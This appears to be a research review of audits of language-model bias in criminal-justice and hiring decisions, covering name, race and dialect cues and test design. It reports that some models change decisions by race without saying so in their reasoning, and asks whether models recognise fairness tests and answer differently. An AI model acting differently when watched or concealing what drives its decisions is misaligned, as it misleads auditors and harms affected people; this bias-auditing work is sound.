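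The largest racial effect runs against the stereotype. When the caller said that the man following them was Black, the average priority in English fell by 0.22 levels, and DeepSeek's fell by 1.13. Guey and colleagues say that research on human dispatchers points the other way. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but say their data can't show whether it did. It is also unclear whom a lower priority would hurt. The suspect may be less likely to face armed officers arriving in a hurry, but the caller waits longer for help.

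A more basic problem is that the race test compares "a Black man" with a man whose race the caller doesn't mention, and never with "a White man". Suppose the average priority is 3.40 when no race is stated and 3.18 for "a Black man". At least three results for "a White man" would fit these figures:

- At 3.40, the models treat a Black suspect as less urgent than a White one.
- At 3.18, mentioning any race lowers the priority, and there is no gap between Black and White suspects.
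- At 3.00, the models treat a Black suspect as more urgent than a White one, in line with the stereotype.

The published data can't distinguish between these, so the test shows that mentioning a Black suspect's race matters but doesn't measure a gap between Black and White suspects.

Each effect also comes from a single invented call. In the call about the drunk man outside the bar, five models raised the priority in English and none lowered it. If each model counts as one observation, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, which is much weaker evidence than the reported p-value of 0.002.

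Religious appearance had larger average effects than gender or race, but the direction varied. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag he had left in the subway but lowered the priority of a call about him standing near a monument. In Mandarin, the average gender gap, ignoring direction, was about twice as large as in English, while the racial gap was about half as large.

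### The police report

Language models can now draft police reports from the audio of an officer's body camera. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences pretrial detention and plea bargains. Some departments already use such tools, although the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) calls both the benefits and the risks "poorly understood".

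The only known test of racial bias in writing police reports comes from Axon, which sells a report-writing tool called Draft One. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes 382 sample transcripts in which only the suspect's race changed, with Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and neutral versions. Axon compared how complete the reports were, whether they matched the transcript, and how many incriminating words they used, such as "fled" instead of "left". It found no statistically significant difference on any of these measures.

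Including both a White and a neutral version makes this design better than the dispatch test in one respect. But Axon doesn't report the gaps it measured or their confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the test might have missed, and the company has an interest in the result. Outsiders would struggle to check real reports because Draft One doesn't save the model's first draft, without which nobody can separate the model's wording from the officer's. According to the digital rights group EFF, Axon defends this by saying that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to keep every draft either.

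### The charging decision

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tested how a model might advise prosecutors who read a police report and decide whether to bring charges. The researchers took 20 real police reports on shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to distribute, varied the race and name of the person arrested, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos recommending what to do. Some prompts assigned the model the role of prosecutor and others the role of defense counsel. The researchers also made a second version of each report with a serious legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional search, to test whether the model would detect it.

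The researchers had expected racial bias but found no stark difference between White and Black suspects. The model consistently favored prosecution, even when it was supposed to be working for the defense or the police had violated the suspect's rights.

This default makes the racial result hard to interpret, because a name can do little to change the outcome if the model recommends prosecution in nearly every case. Pulvino and colleagues suggest that an older model may also have missed subtle signals such as names. That seems less likely, because names affected GPT-3.5's output in hiring tests, and these police reports also varied the stated race. The memos also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because they all come from 20 incidents.

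A model that treats suspects of different races equally could still add to racial disparities. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a tool that pushes every arrest toward prosecution carries that difference into prosecutions. A matched-pair test can't detect this because both suspects have already been arrested.

California prosecutors already use language models to help keep race out of charging decisions. State law requires them to make a first charging decision from a report without names or mentions of race or skin color. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, built a tool that removes these details, and prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In the researchers' tests on American police reports, 3.3% of the edited narratives still contained a detail that the law covers.

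That study measures editing rather than biased decisions, but it is useful for designing decision tests. After the legally required edits, a statistical model could still partly predict the arrested person's race. Removing locations and further physical descriptions eliminated 43% of the remaining signal. A tester who changes only "Black" to "White" in a real police report therefore leaves other clues to race in the text, as also happens with real résumés.

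### Bail and the risk of reoffending

No known audit gives a language model an American bail file and changes only the defendant's race. The closest substitute is *Judging by Appearances?* (Basu, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which combined the facts of Indian bail cases with photographs of Illinois prisoners and asked four small models that can read images whether to grant bail. It paired each set of facts with photographs of Black and White men and women, so the decisions can be compared across race and gender on the same facts.

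The team found no statistically significant differences between the four groups, though the models denied bail to men slightly more often. The models also performed very poorly, with three of the four matching the real decision less than half the time. They expressed high confidence in about 68% of the cases where they wrongly denied bail. Results from a model that barely uses the facts of a case are weak evidence of how a competent one would treat race. It is also unclear how a model interprets an Illinois prison photograph when the case concerns cow slaughter, which is a crime in parts of India.

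Courts also want to know whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,000 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. An earlier study had asked online workers to predict from a short description whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The county also had a score for each defendant from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Mallari and colleagues asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, to make the same prediction as the workers.

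None of the three models was more accurate than the online workers, who had no special training. The best model came close to COMPAS's accuracy, but only when the description included the defendant's race. All three models predicted reoffending more often than the recorded rate of 47.6%, while the workers and COMPAS predicted it at close to that rate. The models' answers matched the workers' majority view for 83% to 87% of defendants, but COMPAS's predictions for only 60% to 67%.

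The racial results depend on whether the models' predictions are compared across groups or with each group's recorded reoffending rate. The models predicted reoffending almost 50% more often for Black defendants than for White or Hispanic ones. Black defendants in these data also had a higher recorded reoffending rate. Relative to each group's recorded rate, the models overestimated reoffending most for Hispanic defendants, then White, then Black.

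Mallari and colleagues also ran every test with and without the defendant's race. Including race changed the accuracy, but in no clear pattern. They never presented a Black defendant as White, so this design has the same gap as the dispatch test. Showing a photo also changed the predictions, even when it was a placeholder that revealed neither race nor gender. In the requests with photos, however, the researchers also told the model that it was a judge. That instruction alone could explain the change, which limits the placeholder's value as a placebo.

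An instruction to ignore protected characteristics did not reliably reduce bias. It sharply reduced the number of defendants Llama predicted would reoffend, which made Llama's predictions less accurate in nearly every setup.

### Why two measures of fairness conflict

The disagreement over the racial results reflects a conflict between two reasonable standards for any risk score. One is that error rates should be equal across races, so that people who won't reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly labeled "high risk". The other is that people labeled "high risk" should reoffend at the same rate in every racial group. When the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, a score generally can't meet both standards.

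In this invented example, 60 of the 100 defendants in group A reoffend, as do 30 of the 100 in group B. The last two columns show two possible tools for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Others labeled high risk | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
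| High-risk people who reoffend | 48 of 56 (86%) | 24 of 38 (63%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

With equal error rates, a "high risk" label is right 86% of the time in group A but only 63% of the time in group B. Group B has more people who won't reoffend, so the same 20% error rate produces more false alarms, and it has fewer people who will reoffend, so fewer of its "high risk" labels are correct. In the last column, the label is right equally often in both groups because false alarms in group B fall from 14 to 4. But a person who won't reoffend then has a 20% chance of being wrongly labeled high risk in group A and only a 6% chance in group B.

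The general relationship is:

odds that a high-risk person reoffends = (p / (1 − p)) × (t / f)

Here p is the group's recorded reoffending rate, t is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and f is the share of other people whom it labels high risk. If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the odds on the left must also differ unless f is zero, which no real tool achieves.

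A tester can therefore make the same tool look fair or unfair by choosing which of these measures to report. The conflict between the measures also doesn't show which group commits more crime. In the Florida data, "reoffending" means an arrest within two years, so the recorded rates depend partly on policing. A matched pair avoids the conflict because the tester only checks whether changing the defendant's race changes the prediction.

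### Verdicts and blame

The largest test of how models judge guilt has them play American jurors, but it doesn't measure a racial or gender gap. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. The paper reports 432,000 verdicts, although its figures (20 models, 12 jurors, four versions and 500 cases) multiply to 480,000.

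Each case has two defendants who face the same evidence. Wu had a model write the cases and gave it examples in which the two defendants share their age, race and gender but differ in wealth, education or temperament. One example pairs a poor 37-year-old Black woman with a rich, educated 37-year-old Black woman. A difference between their verdicts would therefore show something closer to class bias than to gender or racial bias.

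Simulated jurors were harsher if they were conservative, and they responded better to a defendant's statement if the defendant's background suited their politics. Race and gender probably affect how well a background suits a juror's politics, but their effects are mixed with those of class and personality. To measure a racial gap, researchers could reuse the cases and change only the defendant's race, keeping wealth and temperament fixed. The result would still describe individual votes rather than jury verdicts, because the simulated jurors never deliberate.

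The evidence on gender is clearer outside the courtroom. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of man and woman for the poster and the other person, and asked four models whether the poster was at fault.

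Changing one person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favored women. The other person's gender mattered more than the poster's. Making the poster a woman cut the odds that the poster was blamed by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

The overall effect was smaller than these odds suggest. Changes in women's favor exceeded those against them by only 2% to 5% of all comparisons. For most posts, a model was very unlikely to blame the poster, and a ninefold increase in the odds raises a 1% chance of blame only to about 8%.

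Changing one partner's gender also changes whether the couple is heterosexual or same-sex, but this can't explain the main result. Blame rose when the other person was made a woman, whether that made the couple heterosexual (with a male poster) or same-sex (with a female poster).

A Reddit verdict has no burden of proof and no penalty, so these percentages don't carry over to criminal trials. But the pattern matches the dispatch test, where calls with female victims got higher priority. The two studies are a good reason to vary the victim's gender as well as the defendant's in any test of crime decisions, because a test that changes only the defendant's could miss the larger effect.

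### Sentences in Chinese cases

The most thorough test of punishment uses Chinese criminal law, in which professional judges decide the sentence. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started from 1,100 real court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of detail. They asked 16 models for a prison term in months and compared the terms given for different versions of the same document.

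The team tested 96 changes for each model, so about ten should be significant at the 10% level even if none of them affects the model's output. Of the 15 models run at temperature zero, 14 had significantly more significant effects than chance would produce. This shows that details that shouldn't matter affect the models' outputs, but the count of significant effects doesn't measure how many months each change adds.

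Where the defendant's gender made a significant difference, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Hu and colleagues note that research on human decisions has found both patterns. They also report that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed more bias. That makes sense if the real sentences contain the same biases, because a model can then become more accurate by copying them. In that case, a tester who used real sentences as the reference value would reward models for being biased.

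The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months and were usually much harsher. An error of that size would matter more to most defendants than the gender gap.

Chinese ethnic categories don't correspond to American racial ones, so the study can't replace a test of Black and White defendants. No known audit changes only race in full American sentencing files. The closest may be work by Tamkin and colleagues, which, according to Mallari and colleagues, covered parole among other decisions and found bias in some of them. The Chinese study's design would transfer easily. A tester could take American case files of convicted defendants, state the defendant's race as Black in one copy and White in the other, and compare the sentences the model gives, in months.

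## When dialect signals race

The dialect in a cover letter, an interview transcript or a defendant's statement can suggest the person's race even with all names removed. Tests that signal race through dialect give very different results from tests that use names.

### How a dialect test works

The tester writes the same content in Standard American English and in African American English, never states the speaker's race, and asks the model the same question about each version. African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans speak. It has its own consistent grammar, so it isn't standard English with mistakes. Here is a pair written for illustration:

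- **Standard:** "I'm usually at the shop by six, and I haven't ever missed a shift. My manager is happy because she knows I'm going to lock up."
- **African American English:** "I be at the shop by six, and I ain't never missed a shift. My manager happy because she know I'm gon' lock up."

The second version changes five grammatical features. "Be" marks a habit, so "I be at the shop" means the speaker is usually there. "Ain't never" is a double negative, "happy" has no "is" before it, "know" has no final "s", and "gon'" marks the future. Both versions give an employer the same facts about punctuality and reliability.

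Writing pairs of texts that differ only in dialect is harder than swapping the names on résumés. Several studies use the same 2,019 tweets in African American English, which crowd workers translated into standard English. One translation mistranslates "I'm finna go to sleep" ("I'm about to go to sleep") as "I am finally going to sleep". Another replaces the n-word with "guy", so a model might react to the n-word rather than the dialect.

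In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used a program to score how similar the paired tweets were in meaning. The pairs averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, so most translations are close. But standard tweets with some letters swapped at random scored higher, at 0.956. Having a language model write the dialect version is also risky. Earlier studies cited in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that these versions often contain grammatical errors and reinforce stereotypes, so fluent speakers should check every pair.

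### Jobs and verdicts in the 2024 study

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on both employment and crime. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested employment associations by giving language models tweets, asking what each writer did for a living, and measuring how likely each occupation was as the next word. The models linked standard English most strongly to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and African American English to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Jobs linked to African American English generally had lower prestige, but for GPT-3.5 the relationship between dialect and prestige was too weak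 to distinguish from chance.

To test decisions about crime, the researchers told the models that a person was accused of an unspecified offense, gave a tweet as the person's only statement, and compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In another test, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Model | Convicted, African American English | Convicted, standard | Death sentence, African American English | Death sentence, standard |
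|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | Not tested | Not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The overall conviction gap of 6.6 percentage points is much smaller than the gaps of 18.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 points for GPT-4. The overall rates are close to those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so these two models evidently made most of the decisions.

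Hofmann and colleagues adjusted the probability of each answer for how likely the model was to give it with no tweet. A "conviction" therefore means that the tweet pushed the model toward convicting more than toward acquitting, not that GPT-4 would convict half of all defendants because of a tweet.

The results also combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which differ in content. When the team asked about the speakers' IQ, the share labeled "low" was 4.7 points higher for African American English in the translated pairs and 10.8 points higher in the unrelated tweets. Part of the gap in verdicts may likewise come from differences in content rather than dialect.

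The models gave much more flattering answers when the prompt named race than when it only signaled race through dialect. When asked to describe a Black person, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For someone who wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues made this comparison only for adjectives, so it doesn't show whether naming the defendant's race would have changed the verdicts.

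### Names and dialect in 19 models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested both cues on the same 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 144,402 of the more than 4 million judgments it collected concern dialect.

In the name test, the models read short introductions that began with a name, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine", and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points (+0.031 on the paper's scale). The gap wasn't significant for any single model. The four million judgments were divided among the models, questions and four minority groups, which left at most about 750 pairs for each combination. The agreement among models is more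 persuasive, but they all judged the same names and texts, so a quirk in those could have pushed them in the same direction.

Arab names had a larger hireability advantage, at 7.6 points, which was significant in 12 models. Asian names had an advantage of 3.0 points, and Hispanic names had none.

Törnberg rewrote 15 introductions using a list of nine features of African American English. All 19 models rated the dialect version as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points (−0.305), and the gap was significant in 14 of them. The table compares the effects of names and dialect on the same questions. A negative number means a lower share of "yes" answers for the Black name or the dialect text.

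| Question | Black name compared with White name | Dialect compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Professional tone | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |

Among these questions, the two cues have opposite effects only on hireability. An audit that covered only the hireability of people with Black names would therefore miss the lower ratings for self-discipline and everything in the last column.

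The models differed widely in how strongly they reacted to dialect, with the gap in professional tone ranging from 14.5 to 98.8 points. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated 94% of the standard texts as professional and none of the dialect texts, while the share it rated hireable fell from 81% to 54%. It also associated 22% of the dialect texts with prison and 27% with drug use, compared with almost none of the standard texts. Törnberg had screened the introductions to remove words related to the questions, so the dialect alone seems to have prompted these answers.

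In the name test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 69.6% of requests, Qwen2.5-7B to 80.0% and GLM-4.5-Air to 82.0%. In the dialect test, three Gemini models had the lowest rates, at 75.2% to 80.0%. The paper attributes the missing answers to refusals on negative questions in one place and mainly to formatting problems in another. Refusals on questions about prison or drugs would not affect the hireability results, but formatting problems could affect any question. The Gemini models are missing about as many answers as if they had refused three or four of the 16 questions every time, which fits refusals better than formatting problems. Törnberg found no sign that any model refused one dialect more often than the other.

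The small number of texts is a bigger weakness, because 50 rounds of questions can't make up for having only 15 introductions. The number of models with significant results also isn't comparable between the two tests, because Törnberg corrected for 2,964 comparisons in the name test and for only 16 per model in the dialect test. But the difference in corrections can't explain a tenfold difference in the size of the hireability gap.

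### Side-by-side comparison

A recruiter might ask a model to assess applicants one at a time or several together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that this choice can change the dialect gap. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the same 2,019 tweet pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw each tweet separately in one condition and both versions together in the other.

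The gap is measured as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A value of 0.5 means the average difference is half as large as the typical variation between pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, this measure rose by 52% on average when the tweets appeared together, and the number of traits above 0.5 rose from eight to eleven. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits. However, the increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama, so it isn't a general rule.

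Names had no such effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's side-by-side test, where the models always ranked copies equally if they differed only in the name. Two dialect versions differ in almost every sentence, so a model has differences it can use to rank them.

The 30.5-point gap in Törnberg's study may also be larger than it would have been if the models had judged each introduction alone. They judged the introductions in batches of ten, with the dialect of each chosen at random, so nearly every batch contained both dialects.

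Kondapally and colleagues also found that labeling the tweets by dialect often widened the gap in side-by-side ratings. They describe this as contrary to the earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues named a person's race without showing a tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and named its dialect. A model could describe Black people favorably in general and still give a text a lower rating when it is labeled as a stigmatized dialect.

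### Did training correct only the visible cue?

Törnberg suggests that companies' training has corrected the bias that people can easily see. Anyone checking a model will notice if "Lakisha" scores lower than "Emily" on the same text, but a lower score for a text in dialect could look like a fair judgment of the writing. Training might then remove or even reverse the gap for names while leaving the gap for dialect.

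The most direct evidence comes from Hofmann and colleagues, who compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. They scored the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very unfavorable) to 2 (very favorable). When the prompt named Black people, the average score rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect signaled race, it rose only slightly, from −1.15 to −1.03. This supports Törnberg's explanation, but it is a single comparison between two old models, and it concerns adjectives rather than hiring.

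Training might also add to the dialect gap. Companies often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers to steer the language model toward those people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, and all of them scored standard English higher than versions that a rule-based program had converted into African American English. With human-written pairs, only six scored standard English significantly higher, and nine scored African American English higher. The reward models may have penalized the converted text more for being unnatural than for its dialect, although the human-written test was also unusual because it scored each text without a prompt.

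Training models to treat dialects equally has had mixed results so far. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap in scores shrank for half the traits but grew for others, including intelligence.

### Dialect or formality?

The main objection to reading the dialect gap as racial bias is that the rewritten texts may also sound less formal. A recruiter who asks whether someone is hireable may be inviting a judgment of formality, especially for a job that involves writing to customers. Törnberg's results partly fit this objection, because the gaps were largest for professional tone and educated speech, which concern the language. The gap for intelligence, which concerns the person, was smaller, at 17.9 points. But formality alone would not explain why a model would associate the writer with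 prison.

The preprint by Hofmann and colleagues includes relevant controls, but only for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured how much more strongly a text evoked old stereotypes of Black people than other traits. African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006. "Finna" scored 0.070, about twice as much as "fixin to", a Southern phrase with the same meaning. The invented error "he am going" had no effect. These older models were therefore reacting to more than unusual grammar. In newer models, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that sentence structure most strongly triggered a preference for standard English. It also used tweets, so its results may not carry over to formal writing.

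None of these controls tests a hiring decision by a recent model. The most useful addition would be a third version of each text in equally informal standard English. For the pair at the start of this section, that version could read, "I'm usually at the shop by like six, and I've never missed a shift. My manager's happy cause she knows I'm gonna lock up."

Suppose a model would hire 80% of people who write in formal standard English and 50% of those who write in African American English. If it would hire 52% of those who write in informal standard English, formality could explain 28 points of the 30-point gap. If it would hire 78%, formality could explain only 2 points, and the rest would come from the dialect. Speakers of African American English should help match the texts for formality, because someone who looks down on the dialect may call anything written in it informal.

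Even if formality explained the whole gap, the practice could still have a disparate impact by excluding more Black applicants, and an employer would have to ask whether the job requires formal writing. The objection is even weaker for verdicts, because the formality of a defendant's statement is not evidence of guilt.

The informal version wouldn't show whether a model penalizes the dialect because of race or because of its low prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a housing study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that adds Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties. If a model penalized Nigerian Pidgin and African American English but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige would be a better explanation than race.

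## How the test itself changes the result

Names and dialect had opposite effects on hireability in Törnberg's study, even though the same models judged both. How a tester asks for an answer can also change the result, even when the cue stays the same. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that this explains much of the disagreement between bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this holds for hiring, lending and medical triage.

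### Rating people and ranking them

Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and used the claimant's name to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below White claimants, while Black claimants ranked about the same as White claimants. Whether a tester reports a bias for or against Asian people therefore depends on whether the models rate the requests or rank them.

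Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models gave a rating, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applications with ties allowed. The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in each domain and format, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows the main gaps they report between Black and White names, averaged over the five models. A positive number favors Black names.

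| Test | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 rating points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 rating points | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 rating points | −0.015 to +0.021 |
| Hiring, shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking (with later data) | +0.008 places | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The first two rows look like small advantages for Black names. The lending gap is three standard errors from zero, which would be convincing if it were the only comparison. With 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0014 to be statistically significant, unless several others are also small. The p-value for the lending gap is between 0.002 and 0.003. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could interpret the ratings as showing a small but consistent advantage, about half the size of the one Lukk found.

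To check for a format effect, the tester has to test whether the gap differs between the two formats, not just whether it is significant in one and not the other. In the first round of hiring data, the gap was +0.04 standard deviations in the ratings, which was barely significant, and +0.02 in the rankings, which was not significant. The two gaps differ little, and the ranking result is less precise.

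### What the null result excludes

The planted gaps provide limited reassurance, because the test reliably recovered only those much larger than the gap in dispute. The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. For hiring, they rule out a gap between Black and White names of more than 0.084 points in the ratings or 0.052 places in the rankings, in either direction. Both limits are below the gap sizes Lukk published. The rankings for lending and triage were less precise. They had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least 0.132 places for lending or 0.232 places for triage.

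However, the ranking limit applies to Black applicants, while the penalty Lukk found was for Asian claimants. The main comparison that Vohra and Ravikiran fixed in advance has the same weakness, because it tested whether the gap for Black applicants reverses between formats, and Lukk had found no penalty for Black claimants in the rankings. For Asian applicants in hiring, the difference between formats was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24. That interval is too wide to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's, which would be roughly 0.1 on the same scale.

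Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. Asian claimants again ranked slightly lower (by 0.064 places) and Black claimants again got higher ratings (by 0.193 points), but both intervals include zero. The reversal may therefore be real but specific to charitable aid or to Lukk's texts.

The shortlisting result rules out a gap as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but only for the 12 résumés tested, few of which seem to have been borderline. The result is also an average over five models, and names were the only cue, so it doesn't measure the effect of dialect.

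### List order

When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places (0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap in the rankings. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, so being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic effect.

An effect of this size can create a false racial gap. If a tester always lists the White name first, a model with no racial preference will place White applicants about 0.11 places higher, which is more than the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. Testers can prevent this by putting each group in each position equally often. They can also check whether order matters by running the same list in several orders and comparing the average result for each position.

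### Ties and forced choices

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so their models could rank identical applications equally. In a test that forbids ties, the model must rank one above the other. A model that breaks ties by choosing the first candidate would pick the White name every time if that name always came first, and half the time if the tester used both orders. A rate of half is correct for a model with no preference, but a model that favors each group in half the cases would produce the same rate. Testers should therefore run a version that allows ties and report how often the model uses them.

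Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forced ordering may explain part of Lukk's reversal. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the penalty wasn't limited to lists where the requests were otherwise identical. When they recalculated Lukk's result, the Asian penalty was 0.050 places in those lists and 0.075 in lists of different requests, where the requests' content can also affect the order.

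Models behave the same way when dividing money as they do with ties. When requests differed only in race or gender, the typical model in Lukk's test split $10,000 equally every time. When each name came with a different story, equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias.

That conclusion may be too strong because the averages ignore the direction of each model's gap. Suppose an unbiased model's amounts vary randomly, so that White names get $80 more than Black names in one sample and $80 less in the next. The average gap is zero, but it becomes $80 if the direction is ignored. Equal splitting removes this noise, while varied stories bring it back. A placebo set with names from only one group, like the one Vohra and Ravikiran used for their rankings, would show how much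 of the $121 is noise.

### Wording and mismatched files

In hiring, two rewordings of the rating instruction changed the racial gap on the same résumés by only −0.01 and −0.02 rating points, with intervals within about 0.08 of zero. Having the models submit their answers through a software function, as they might in an automated hiring system, produced no significant gap, though the shortlisting interval (−1.2 to +4.2 points) is too wide to exclude a meaningful one.

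These were small changes to a short instruction, so the results don't conflict with the larger effects that Gan and colleagues found when the task and tone changed along with the wording. Researchers can check for wording effects by running several wordings on identical files and estimating how much the gap changes.

On identical résumés, the rewording had an effect of −0.01 standard deviations. The larger effect that first appeared, −0.32 standard deviations against Black names, came from the side test, which had put those names on weaker résumés. This happened because the schedule stepped through résumés and names in a regular pattern whose numbers shared a common factor, so each résumé was repeatedly paired with the same subset of names.

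A tester can catch this error without knowing its cause by giving every file a baseline score and comparing the average scores of the files that each group's names appeared on. In the main test, both averages were 3.18. Any subset of the data needs the same check, including the data left after refusals, because missing answers can unbalance a balanced design.

### Reasoning on or off

Most of the models in the main test answered without reasoning first. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two of them, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the drop could be due to chance. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports lower bias with reasoning, but only for some models and only on tests of associations.

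Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the effect of reasoning depends on the rest of the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed a racial gap in hiring decisions, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A tester should use the same setting as the employer, then run the other setting on the same files to measure the difference.

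Bias can affect a model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning, so measuring it requires comparing outcomes. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases.

### When models recognize a fairness test

A model that recognizes a fairness test might answer more carefully than it would for a real employer. Gao and Kreiss found a shift toward "they" with test-like prompts, which fits this concern.

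To measure how often models recognized a fairness test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new conversation, and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in the other it answered in its own words. The table shows the results.

| What the original request showed | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
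|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, so the 74% is a false-alarm rate. The list evidently suggested the answer. Without that row, a tester could mistake the 70% above it for proof that models recognize disguised tests. What the models write unprompted suggests that they almost never do, though a model may suspect a test without saying so. Questions about whether a model recognizes a test therefore need a placebo as much as hiring questions do.

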